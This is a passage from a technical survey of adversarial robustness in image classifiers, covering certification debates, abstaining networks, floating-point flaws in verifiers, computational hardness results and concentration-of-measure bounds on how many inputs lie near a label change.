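Proposition 4 depends on what "certified" means. Izza and Marques-Silva quote a 2019 definition by Cohen and others, under which a classifier is certifiably robust if one can easily obtain, for any input, a guarantee that the label is constant on some set around it. They take "any input" literally and fix one ε for all inputs, so only a constant classifier qualifies. In 2023 they called certification efforts "necessarily futile". They also criticised VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify networks, because it samples its test inputs from existing datasets. In their view, any network found robust by such a test is guaranteed not to be robust. In the conference version, they wrote more mildly that certification efforts "can be ineffective".

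The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion conflates robustness around tested inputs with robustness at untested ones. A certificate for the input 0.7 at radius 0.005 means that all inputs from 0.695 to 0.705 get the label 1, which is true even though there is an unstable point at 0.69459459. Five such certificates would not show that the classifier is robust at inputs nobody tested. Even the quoted definition is easier to satisfy than Proposition 4 suggests if the size of the set may vary from input to input. Every input off the decision boundary has some positive radius within which the label stays the same, and in the one-feature example only a single number has no such radius.

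Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate part of this, replying that a guarantee covering only a fixed list of inputs defeats the purpose of machine learning, which is to handle new ones. One can assume that new inputs follow the same distribution as the training data, but this gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and inputs outside that distribution remain possible. This is a fair objection to careless reporting. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a decision tree that is robust on 70% of one test set and on 40% of another whose points lie close to those of the first. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the certified robustness of neural networks varies far more than their accuracy across random training seeds. It also reports that a network may be better than average on one test set but not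 on a second.

Calzavara and colleagues propose a stricter test called resilience. The classifier must be robust at the test input and also keep a constant label around every input in a neighbourhood of it. In their example, the tree scores 40% on both test sets. When the neighbourhood and the attacker's limit are balls under the same norm, of radius *r* and ε, resilience is local robustness at radius *r* + ε. This follows from the connectedness proof, because a classifier that is locally constant throughout the ball of radius *r* has a single label on that ball, and therefore on the ball of radius *r* + ε. Resilience therefore fails near the decision boundary, as any test of local robustness must.

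Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend certificates for single inputs on practical grounds. They argue that a proof ends the cycle of new attacks breaking new defences, and that robustness to $\ell_p$ perturbations is a minimum requirement where security matters. Both arguments hold even if some inputs can't be certified. A system that tries to certify each input as it arrives can refuse to answer when it finds no certificate.

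### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built networks that do this. They accept that no useful classifier is locally robust everywhere, and add a label ⊥, which means "no answer". A classifier *F* is globally robust in their sense if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label or at least one of them gets ⊥:

$$\|x_1 - x_2\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1) = F(x_2) \;\text{ or }\; F(x_1) = \bot \;\text{ or }\; F(x_2) = \bot.$$

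A useful classifier can satisfy this by returning ⊥ on a strip between any two classes that is too wide for a step of size ε to cross.

To decide when to abstain, they use Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. Let $y_i$ be the network's score for label *i*, $K_i$ an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of that score, and *j* the label with the highest score. Within a distance *r* of the input, the score for *j* can fall by at most $K_j r$, and the score for a rival *i* can rise by at most $K_i r$. The network therefore computes

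$$y_\bot = \max_{i \neq j} \big( y_i + (K_i + K_j)\, r \big)$$

and returns *j* only if $y_j$ is larger than $y_\bot$. Whenever it returns an ordinary label, no rival can overtake that label anywhere within *r*.

Setting *r* = ε/2 is enough for global robustness at ε. Suppose two inputs at most ε apart both get ordinary labels. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so the underlying network must give it both labels, which means they are the same. For the one-feature classifier and ε = 0.01, the strip runs from about 0.6896 to 0.6996, and 0.7 keeps its label. Calzavara and colleagues describe a way to convert an existing classifier without retraining it, by returning ⊥ wherever an analysis cannot show that the label is constant on the ε-ball. In the same example, this would double the width of the strip, and 0.7 would fall inside it.

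The connectedness theorem still applies when a classifier can abstain. If ⊥ counts as a label, the one-feature classifier has two unstable points instead of one, at the two edges of the strip. Leino and colleagues only stop counting a switch to or from ⊥ as a failure, which is reasonable where a person can take over the undecided cases. But an attacker who wants to stop the system from answering can exploit these switches, since a change of about 0.0004 is enough to move 0.7 into the strip.

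A network that always returns ⊥ is also globally robust, so global robustness means little unless we also know how often the network abstains. Leino and colleagues report how often their networks' predictions were correct, ignoring abstentions, and how often they were both correct and certified under the ℓ2 norm. The difference is the share of test images on which the network had the correct label but abstained.

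| Test images | Certified radius | Right before abstaining | Right and certified | Correct labels withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 13.1% |

The CIFAR-10 radius is about 0.14, well under the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, yet abstaining still loses correct answers on nearly a fifth of the test set. Training for certification had already lowered accuracy by 8.7 points from the 85.7% that a network of the same design reached with ordinary training. Some of the abstentions are probably unnecessary, because an attack within the same radius left 69.2% of the images correctly labelled, while only 58.4% were certified. The images in between may well be robust. Leino and colleagues estimate that the tightest conceivable bound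 on the Lipschitz constant would raise the certified share from 58% to about 64%.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid the extra label. They define the network's confidence as the gap between its highest and second-highest scores, and require a constant label only around inputs where the confidence is at least δ. Their program searches for the smallest δ at which this holds for all inputs, including meaningless ones. In one test on MNIST, the perturbation blacked out a 3-by-3 square in the middle of the picture. The program found the exact confidence above which this could never change the network's label from "2" to "3". Estimates from sampled inputs were about a third of that value, so using them would have classed many vulnerable inputs as safe. This supports Izza and Marques-Silva's warning about sampling.

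### Probabilities can be continuous and still steep

The theorem concerns labels. Most networks also output a probability for each label, which can change gradually. For these classifiers, Turnbull and Čevora define stability as continuity, meaning that the change in the output can be kept as small as desired by making the change in the input small enough. Such classifiers can be continuous without being constant, so the theorem does not apply to them.

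Continuity alone promises very little, however. Suppose the probability of label 1 in the one-feature example is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - 0.69459)}}.$$

This function is continuous for every *k*. Increasing the input from 0.694 to 0.695 raises the probability by about a quarter of a percentage point when *k* = 10, but from 0.3% to 98% when *k* = 10,000. Turnbull and Čevora acknowledge this problem, noting that a continuous function can look discontinuous to anyone who sees the input only at limited resolution.

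The two curves differ in their Lipschitz constant, *k*/4, which is 2.5 for the gentle curve and 2,500 for the steep one. For the probability to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, the input must change by at least 0.4 divided by this constant, which is 0.16 on the gentle curve and 0.00016 on the steep one.

Some verification work therefore requires that outputs differ by at most some δ whenever inputs differ by at most ε. A useful network can meet this condition at every input. But as Izza and Marques-Silva object, outputs of 0.499 and 0.501 are nearly equal and still lead to different labels when the cut-off is 0.5. When someone has to use the probability to decide whether to stop a passenger at a scanner, there are again two outcomes and the theorem applies. Turnbull and Čevora see the practical aim as a classifier that is certain where the answer is certain and uncertain near the boundary. The steep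 curve fails to do this at 0.695, where it assigns a probability of 98% to an input 0.0004 from the point where the label switches.

### How many unstable points, and where

The theorem guarantees at least one unstable point but sets no upper limit on how many a classifier can have. The one-feature classifier has exactly one. A classifier that returns "low" for fractions and "high" for all other numbers is unstable everywhere, because every interval contains numbers of both kinds.

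Turnbull and Čevora suggest that image networks tend towards this extreme. They mark four points on the diagonal of the unit square from (0, 1) to (1, 0), at horizontal positions 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and colour every point of the square according to which of the four is nearest in ℓ1 distance. They write that in the speckled areas of the resulting picture, every neighbourhood contains different colours. But the coordinates of each marked point sum to 1, so for any (*a*, *b*) with *a* at least 2/3 and *b* at least 3/4, all four distances equal *a* + *b* − 1. The four points therefore tie throughout that corner, and the speckles there probably come from rounding errors. With exact arithmetic and a fixed rule for ties, the corner would have one colour.

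The theorem also does not determine where the unstable points lie. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier is locally robust with radius ε at two inputs with different labels, those inputs are more than 2ε apart. The training points 0.4 and 0.7 are 0.3 apart, so no classifier that labels them differently can have a radius of 0.15 or more at both. A classifier that switches at 0.55 can have any radius below 0.15 at both points. The fitted classifier switches at 0.69459, which limits the radius to about 0.0054, roughly 28 times smaller. Each classifier labels all the training data correctly and has exactly one unstable point.

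## Computational instability and the need for a minimum size

The one-feature classifiers that switch at 0.55 and at 0.69459 are both formally unstable, though one can be about 28 times more robust at the training points than the other. The formal definition cannot register this difference, because it covers distances of every size down to zero. Turnbull and Čevora therefore add a second definition. Computational instability is the same claim with ε held above "some minimum resolution". For a chosen minimum ε<sub>min</sub> greater than zero, a classifier *h* is computationally unstable if

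$$\forall \varepsilon \ge \varepsilon_{\min} \;\; \exists\, x, y \in \Omega : \quad d(x,y) \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; h(x) \neq h(y).$$

The purpose of the minimum, they write, is that images should change label only for some "perceptible" change in input.

### Raising the minimum

Two inputs within ε<sub>min</sub> of each other are also within every larger ε of each other. Computational instability therefore needs to be tested only at ε<sub>min</sub>, and every formally unstable classifier is also computationally unstable, whatever the minimum. The two definitions give different results only on input spaces with gaps. For example, no classifier is formally unstable on stored 8-bit images, but every classifier that uses two labels is computationally unstable on them when the minimum is one brightness level.

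The same holds input by input. Let the unstable set be

$$U_\varepsilon = \{\, x \in \Omega : \exists\, y \in \Omega,\; d(x,y) \le \varepsilon,\; h(y) \neq h(x) \,\}.$$

As ε grows, so does the ball around each input, so $U_\varepsilon$ can gain inputs but never lose any. Setting a minimum size therefore doesn't make any input stable on its own. For the classifier that switches at 0.69459, $U_\varepsilon$ runs from about 0.6936 to 0.6956 at ε = 0.001, and from about 0.6846 to 0.7046 at ε = 0.01, which includes the training point 0.7.

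If we applied the minimum to the perturbation itself, counting a change of label only when the change of input was big enough to notice, we would exclude the wrong inputs. Suppose a classifier outputs "high" only between 0.5 and 0.501, and the minimum is 0.01. Starting from 0.499, the label changes only for moves of 0.001 to 0.002, so 0.499 would count as stable. But the panda example alarmed people because the label changed under a perturbation too small to see.

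Classifiers differ in how many of the relevant inputs lie in $U_\varepsilon$ at the chosen size. The table compares two classifiers on the line from 0 to 1, with inputs spread evenly.

| ε | Share of inputs in $U_\varepsilon$, one switch at 0.5 | Share of inputs in $U_\varepsilon$, 20 evenly spaced switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 100% |

Both are formally unstable, and both are computationally unstable at every minimum. The shares also depend on which inputs occur. If all inputs lie below 0.3 or above 0.7, none of them are in $U_\varepsilon$ for the classifier with one switch, even at ε = 0.05.

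Turnbull and Čevora also appeal to this quantity. They write that neither kind of instability need be a problem if the unstable region is small, and they would like it to be unlikely that an input picked at random is an unstable point. For formal instability, this condition is easy to meet. A single point on a line has no length, and neither do 20 points, so a random input practically never lands on one. The condition distinguishes between classifiers only when ε is above zero, and then "picked at random" needs a specified distribution, since a point drawn uniformly from the image cube looks like static. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) similarly describes classifiers that each have a single boundary point and therefore a high score for what it calls class stability.

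Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, constructed an example with images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear classifier on 5,000 images of each class. Its weights were near 0 on the left half and near 1 on the right, and it separated new images perfectly. An image reaches the decision boundary only when its right half is turned mid-grey, and people also see the result as lying between the classes. The classifier is formally unstable, as it must be. But if we take the weights to be exactly 0 and 1, no image of either class enters $U_\varepsilon$ under ℓ∞ until ε reaches 0.5, half the full range of brightness.

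### Three sizes that could serve as the minimum

Turnbull and Čevora's sentence mentions both a minimum resolution and a perceptible change, which are different sizes. There is also a third candidate.

- The resolution limit is the smallest change that a sensor, file format or computer can represent. For 8-bit colour values it is one level, or 1/255.
- The perceptibility threshold is the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate. It varies with the person, the picture and the viewing conditions.
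- The label-preserving radius is the largest distance from an input within which the correct label cannot change. Every input has its own.

Goodfellow and colleagues use all of these in one paper. They call the panda's perturbation "imperceptibly small", which is a claim about observers. They match its size to the smallest bit of the file format, which appeals to the resolution limit. They defend the visible MNIST perturbations by saying that people can still read the digits, which is an argument about the correct label.

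The smallest change an observer can notice may be larger or smaller than the label-preserving radius. On the same line, suppose the true label changes at 0.5 and an observer notices only changes of 0.02 or more. A minimum based on perception is too strict at 0.51, where the label-preserving radius is 0.01 and even a perfect classifier has to change its label within a distance the observer cannot see. It is needlessly lenient at 0.9, where the radius is 0.4 and it would be reasonable to demand a constant label for changes of 0.3, which the observer sees easily.

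The choice of size also affects the choice of norm. The ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value, suits the resolution limit well because a file format rounds each colour value separately. It is less suited to perception because, as Tanay and Griffin point out, changing one corner pixel by ε and changing the entire image by ε have the same ℓ∞ size, though a person would not call them equally large. They consider ℓ∞ "reasonable but arbitrary" for this purpose, and use ℓ2.

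### From any picture to any other in 255 steps

Whichever size we choose, a useful classifier will break the rule somewhere. Take any two 8-bit pictures of the same dimensions and change the first into the second in steps, each time moving every colour value that still differs one level closer to its target. No value starts more than 255 levels away, so this takes at most 255 steps, compared with up to 38 million for the chain in the previous section, which changed one value at a time. If a classifier labels the two original pictures differently, its label changes at one of the steps, although no colour value moves more than one level in a step.

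A larger minimum size shortens the chain of steps from one image to another. On CIFAR-10, where the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8 levels, changes of that size turn any picture into any other in at most 32 steps. At the MNIST limit of 0.25, four steps turn any digit into any other.

The argument also applies to people who always answer "panda" or "gibbon" and always give the same answer to the same picture. Such a person must give different answers to some pair of neighbouring pictures, quite possibly without being able to tell them apart. Real observers may answer the same picture differently on different occasions. If the chance that someone says "panda" falls from 98% to 2% along the chain, it follows only that some step lowers it by at least 0.38 percentage points, so the change need not be abrupt. Turnbull and Čevora exclude this case by assuming that a classifier's output is repeatable.

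They illustrate human instability with well-known collages in which small dogs are hard to tell from muffins or fried chicken. They think people's unstable points are in some sense better than a network's, since nobody would switch from an obvious pig to an airliner after a faint change. They suggest that we want a classifier to be unstable in exactly the way people are. This seems to state the goal better than a minimum ε does. On a chain of images from a panda to a gibbon, we expect a person to switch labels somewhere in the middle, where the picture is ambiguous. GoogLeNet had already switched at the altered panda of 2014, which is one step from the original.

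The chain is a version of the ancient Greek sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. For images, the tempting premise is that two indistinguishable pictures must get the same label.

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce formalised such cases in 1956, in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and the last with five, each a hundredth of a cube sweeter than the one before. A drinker who prefers the first cup to the last will still be indifferent between any two neighbours. Luce's semiorder is an ordering in which *a* ranks above *b* only if it exceeds *b* by a noticeable amount. Being indistinguishable is therefore not transitive. If a person can notice a difference in grey only when it is at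 least 5 levels, then 100 looks the same as 104, and 104 the same as 108, but 100 and 108 look different.

Having the same label is transitive, so if every indistinguishable pair had to share a label, and a change of one level is too small to see, every picture in the chain would have the same label. A useful classifier therefore has to give different labels to some pair of pictures that nobody can tell apart. Requiring indistinguishable pictures to share a label becomes reasonable if we apply the requirement only to pictures on which people agree. Suppose people agree on the first 100 pictures of a chain and on the last 100. A classifier can give each of those groups one label and switch anywhere among the pictures in between, without separating two neighbours on which people agree.

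### Changes that a sensor discards

The resolution limit is the easiest of the three sizes to state exactly, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave the best-known argument for using it. An image with 8 bits per colour value contains no information below 1/255 of the brightness range. They write that it is "not rational" for a classifier to respond to a perturbation if every element of it is smaller than that. They limit the claim to problems with well-separated classes, so it does not cover inputs in the middle of a chain.

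If an attacker edits a stored picture, the argument is sound but applies to little. Adding 0.3 of a level to a stored value of 100 and saving the file gives 100 again, so the classifier never receives the change. If the attacker instead alters the scene before the camera records it, the same shift can change what is stored. It can raise a value from 100.4, which the camera would store as 100, to 100.7, which it stores as 101. If the fractional parts of the original values are spread evenly, the shift moves about 30% of the stored values by a whole level and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average change over the picture is still about 0.3 of a level.

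That average matters because a classifier can add up contributions from the whole picture. By Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the shift in a linear score, ε*mn*, a change of one level in all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, with weights of average size 0.01, gives

$$\varepsilon m n = \frac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9.$$

If a logistic function converts the score to a probability, a shift of 5.9 is enough to lower the probability of a label from 95% to 5%. The scene perturbation of 0.3 of a level would still shift the score by about 1.8 after the camera's rounding.

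If each value moves one level up or down at random and all weights have size 0.01, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than when they all have the same sign. This makes it hard to teach a classifier to ignore changes below its resolution by adding noise during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with two kinds of random noise, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the single-step adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

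Tanay and Griffin object that a shift of ε*mn* means little by itself, because the score also grows with *n*. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, the ratio of shift to score stays constant. They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s by enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels. The linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both lengths correspond to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

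The objection is right that 5.9 has to be compared with something. In Tanay and Griffin's black and white pictures, a one-level change shifts the score by 5,000/255, or about 20, but each picture's score is about 2,500 from the decision boundary. The same shift would be decisive for a classifier whose scores usually lie within 3 of the boundary. Their enlarged digits are weaker evidence about photographs, because stretching a digit adds pixels but no detail, whereas a real photograph at higher resolution gives a classifier new patterns to use. The calculation shows that a change at the resolution limit can be large enough to matter, but whether it does depends on how far typical inputs lie from the decision boundary.

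### Rounding inside the computer

Once a program has loaded an image, a different resolution limit applies, because networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> apart, so roughly 65,800 of them fit into one brightness level.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) defines a "fixed-size fixed-precision" space as one in which every input fits into a bounded number of bits and any two different inputs are at least some distance μ > 0 apart. This definition covers both files and floating-point formats. As with stored images, formal instability is impossible in such a space, so strictly speaking no classifier that runs on a computer is formally unstable. The theorem of the previous section describes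 the exact mathematical function that the program approximates.

The approximation also causes instability, because a program rounds after each operation and its result can depend on the number format and the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives short examples. Working from left to right, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. In 64 bits, 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup> can come to 0, while 2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 gives 1. The order of additions in a network varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch. The same stored image can therefore get different labels on different machines, and none of the definitions so far allow for a change of label at distance zero.

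Most certificates are proofs about the exact function. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs where such a proof fails for the running program. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that in principle either proves robustness or finds a counterexample.

1. They started with 32 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the verifier had declared robust, at ℓ∞ limits of 0.1 and 2/255.
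2. They darkened each image until the verifier would only just declare it robust.
3. They had the verifier find an image in the ball where the network came closest to changing its label.
4. They added random changes of around 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to that image, staying inside the ball, until the label given by the running network changed or they ran out of attempts.

Running each network in five ways gave 320 cases, and Jia and Rinard found a false certificate in 82 of them, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. They had tuned every image to the verifier's limit, so these figures do not estimate how often certificates fail on ordinary images. But such borderline images always exist, for much the same reason that labels have to change somewhere. As we move continuously from an input with a robust label to an input with another label, the network's worst score margin within the ball passes from positive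 to negative, and just before the margin reaches zero, the proof holds by less than the rounding error.

A verifier that underestimates robustness leaves some margin for rounding error. CROWN, which Jia and Rinard also tested, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened versions. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether such a margin is large enough. He used a certifier that is formally proven correct and computes in exact fractions, and still found false certificates for networks running in floating point. The radii at which he found them vary with the precision of the floating-point format.

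| Number format of the network | ℓ2 radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 64-bit | 10<sup>−16</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |

The 32-bit radii are far too small to matter for pictures. Murray also searched only 8-bit images at ordinary radii, from 0.141 on CIFAR-10 to 0.3 on MNIST, and found no false certificate for any normally trained network. His search could have missed some, but rounding does not appear to be a practical problem for normally trained networks on 8-bit images.

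This changes when an attacker can choose the network's weights. Murray altered an MNIST network to magnify rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false at the ordinary radius, with both the original and the counterexample being 8-bit images. On CIFAR-10 the number was 370, or 7.9% of the certificates. Szász and colleagues, who also used deliberately manipulated networks, distinguish theoretical soundness, which covers the exact function, from practical soundness, which covers whatever the deployed program may output. None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound.

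Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger ball than the one claimed, for instance 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because nobody has bounded the error that the extra radius is supposed to cover. Murray computes an error bound for the entire ball and requires the network's score margin to exceed it. This requirement eliminates few certificates except on CIFAR-10. Jia and Rinard instead suggest coarser arithmetic. If all weights and intermediate values are multiples of fixed step sizes, and the product of those steps is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of that product removes the error.

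### Instability and the cost of computation

In this literature, "computational" also has meanings unrelated to a minimum size. One concerns whether a program could compute a classifier on the real numbers at all. A program can read only finitely many digits of its input, and if the input is exactly on the decision boundary, no finite number of digits determines the label. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) therefore concludes that a classifier on a box of real inputs may not be computable unless it is constant.

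More often the word refers to the amount of work a problem takes. An input may lie in $U_\varepsilon$ even if nobody can find, in a reasonable time, the perturbation that changes its label. Turnbull and Čevora mean this kind of difficulty when they write that adversarial examples are a problem in practice only because attackers can find them. They recommend denying attackers access to the classifier or limiting the number of queries. Either measure makes the search harder but does not change $U_\varepsilon$. The protection is also incomplete, since an attacker can often build an adversarial example on one network and use it against another.

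Marro and Lombardi prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network, a common type, has an adversarial example within ε of a given input. Choosing a network's parameters so that it is robust at even one input belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe are harder still. But these results concern the worst case, and the proofs use networks built to encode logical formulas. When Marro and Lombardi ran a pool of seven ordinary attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the attacks overestimated the exact distance to the decision boundary by only 2% to 5% on average. Worst-case hardness therefore gave those networks hardly any protection.

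Designers can use cryptography to make adversarial examples hard to find. Marro and Lombardi describe a construction from *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* in which every input must come with a valid digital signature. Perturbed inputs with valid signatures exist, but an attacker without the secret key would need an unrealistic amount of computation to forge a signature. This construction suits messages from a known sender better than street photographs.

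In other constructions the attack is trivial but the defence is hard. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) builds on one by Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn. Each input is a single bit followed by a long string. In class 0 the bit is 0 and the string comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from true randomness without a secret key. In class 1 the bit is 1 and the string is truly random. Reading the first bit classifies every unaltered input correctly. An attacker who may change one bit can make the first bit 0 in every input, so the classifier has to tell the strings apart. Someone with the key can do this efficiently, but no efficient learning algorithm can extract the key from examples.

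Degwekar and colleagues note that the efficient robust classifier in this construction tolerates only a fixed number of changed bits. Using error-correcting codes, they construct tasks where an efficient robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of all bits but is still infeasible to learn. They also construct tasks for which robust classifiers exist but all are too slow to use.

Degwekar and colleagues doubt that image recognition is like this, but the question is open. They prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is hard, the task would yield a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on such functions, and they would find it very surprising if classifying natural images produced one. They suggest that if efficient robust image classifiers exist, there is probably an efficient way to learn them. However,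 their proof counts a task as hard to learn only if a single efficient attacker can defeat every classifier that an efficient algorithm could learn, so robust image classifiers could still be hard to learn in a weaker sense.

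## How many inputs lie close to a label change

No useful classifier can avoid unstable points, but instability would rarely matter if the unstable set $U_\varepsilon$ contained only a tiny share of the inputs. Turnbull and Čevora conclude, from an argument that contains a mistake, that this share shrinks to zero as the number of pixels grows, and the first protection they recommend against attackers is higher image resolution. For pictures spread evenly over the input space, the truth is closer to the opposite. Photographs are a harder case because they occupy a very small and unusual part of that space.

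### The argument for higher resolution

Let *n* be the number of colour values in a picture. The argument has four steps.

1. Shifting, rotating or mirroring a picture does not change its correct label. The number of such transformations grows no faster than about $n^2$.
2. If a picture lies near the decision boundary, its transformed copies do too, so a higher resolution brings more unstable points.
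3. The ball of radius ε around each copy has volume $\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma(n/2+1)}\,\varepsilon^n$, where Γ is a continuous version of the factorial. This volume shrinks far faster than $n^2$ grows, so the total volume of the balls tends to zero.
4. The boundary has many other points, but the whole input space is a cube of volume 1, so the same limit holds for the boundary as a whole.

The volume calculation in step 3 is correct. On CIFAR-10, where *n* is 3,072, a ball of radius 0.1 has a volume of roughly 10<sup>−6,538</sup>, and about ten million such balls have a total volume below 10<sup>−6,530</sup>.

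Step 4 does not follow. A decision boundary has infinitely many points, and knowing that the balls around them have a total volume of at most 1 does not tell us how much of the cube they fill. For example, a classifier might read a single colour value and return "bright" if it is at least 0.5. The inputs within 0.1 of its boundary are those where that value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which is 20% of the cube whatever *n* is. Covering this strip on CIFAR-10 would take more than 10<sup>6,536</sup> balls of radius 0.1. The volume of each ball shrinks as the resolution rises, but the number of balls needed grows just as fast.

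Shifting a picture can change this classifier's label, which step 1 rules out. But many pictures also lie close to a label change under a classifier that returns "bright" if the colour values sum to at least *n*/2, and shifts do not affect that sum. A picture's ℓ2 distance to this boundary is the difference between its sum and *n*/2, divided by √*n*. For a picture drawn uniformly from the cube, the sum has a standard deviation of √(*n*/12), so √*n* cancels and the typical distance does not depend on resolution. About 27% of the cube lies within 0.1 of the boundary, and about 92% lies within 0.5.

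### A bound for every classifier on the cube

Both examples show concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a set fills half the space, almost all the remaining points are close to it. For the cube, the exact bound follows from a result about the normal distribution. Let Φ(*t*) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*.

1. Draw *n* independent standard normal numbers and treat them as a point. If a set of such points has probability Φ(α), the set of all points within distance *r* of it has probability at least Φ(α + *r*). This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.
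2. Replace each coordinate *z* with Φ(*z*). This turns a normal number into one spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the cloud of normal points becomes an even distribution over the cube.
3. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Two points that were *r* apart therefore end up at most *r*/√(2π) apart.
4. Take a set *A* in the cube with volume Φ(α). The normal points that map into *A* also have probability Φ(α). Every point within √(2π)·ε of them maps to a point within ε of *A*.

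Writing $A_\varepsilon$ for the set of all inputs within ℓ2 distance ε of *A*, this gives

$$\mathrm{vol}(A_\varepsilon) \ge \Phi\big(\alpha + \sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\big).$$

If a label fills half the cube, α is 0. At ε = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.895, so inputs that have other labels but lie within 0.5 of this one make up at least 39.5% of the cube. If two labels each fill half, the bound applies to both, and at least 79% of all inputs lie within 0.5 of a label change. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, changes each value by about a third of one brightness level. The bound is nearly the best possible for small ε. At ε = 0.1 it gives at least 19.8%, and the actual share for the classifier that uses only one value is 20%.

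The bound does not depend on *n*, so for such a classifier the share of inputs that are unstable at a fixed ℓ2 distance cannot shrink to zero as *n* grows. If the distance instead corresponds to a fixed change in each colour value, the guaranteed share of unstable inputs grows with resolution.

| Picture | Colour values | ℓ2 length of a one-level change in every value | Guaranteed share within that distance of another label |
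|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.11 | 22% |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.22 | 41% |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1.52 | 99.98% |

A classifier can have a much smaller unstable set if one label covers almost the whole cube, but then a larger share of the inputs with other labels is unstable. With a thousand labels, at least one covers at most a thousandth of the cube, and at least 99.3% of the inputs with that label lie within 0.5 of an input with a different label.

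Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used this inequality to bound the robustness of every classifier. (Their simplified version has 2π in an exponent where the formula above gives π.) They point out that the result is weak for the ℓ∞ norm on the cube. The classifier that reads one value shows why, since at any resolution only 6.3% of inputs lie within the usual ℓ∞ limit (8/255) of its boundary.

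These figures count every change of label, including those a perfect classifier must make. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) instead used the error-region definition, under which an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong about the altered input. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the cube, the formula above implies that half of all inputs lie within 0.93 of a mislabelled one and 99% lie within 1.86, which is about 1.2 brightness levels per value at ImageNet size. Their general theorem extends this reasoning to any space with concentration of measure. They left open whether real images form such a space.

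### Counting changed pixels

Stored pictures form a grid, so the bound for the continuous cube does not apply to them directly. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a version for the grid. They call a class "interesting" if it is not empty and contains at most half of all possible pictures. At most one class can be too large to qualify, and it would consist mainly of static. For pictures of *s* by *s* pixels and any *c* > 0, changing at most *cs* + 2 pixels is enough to change the label of all but a fraction $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the pictures in every interesting class.

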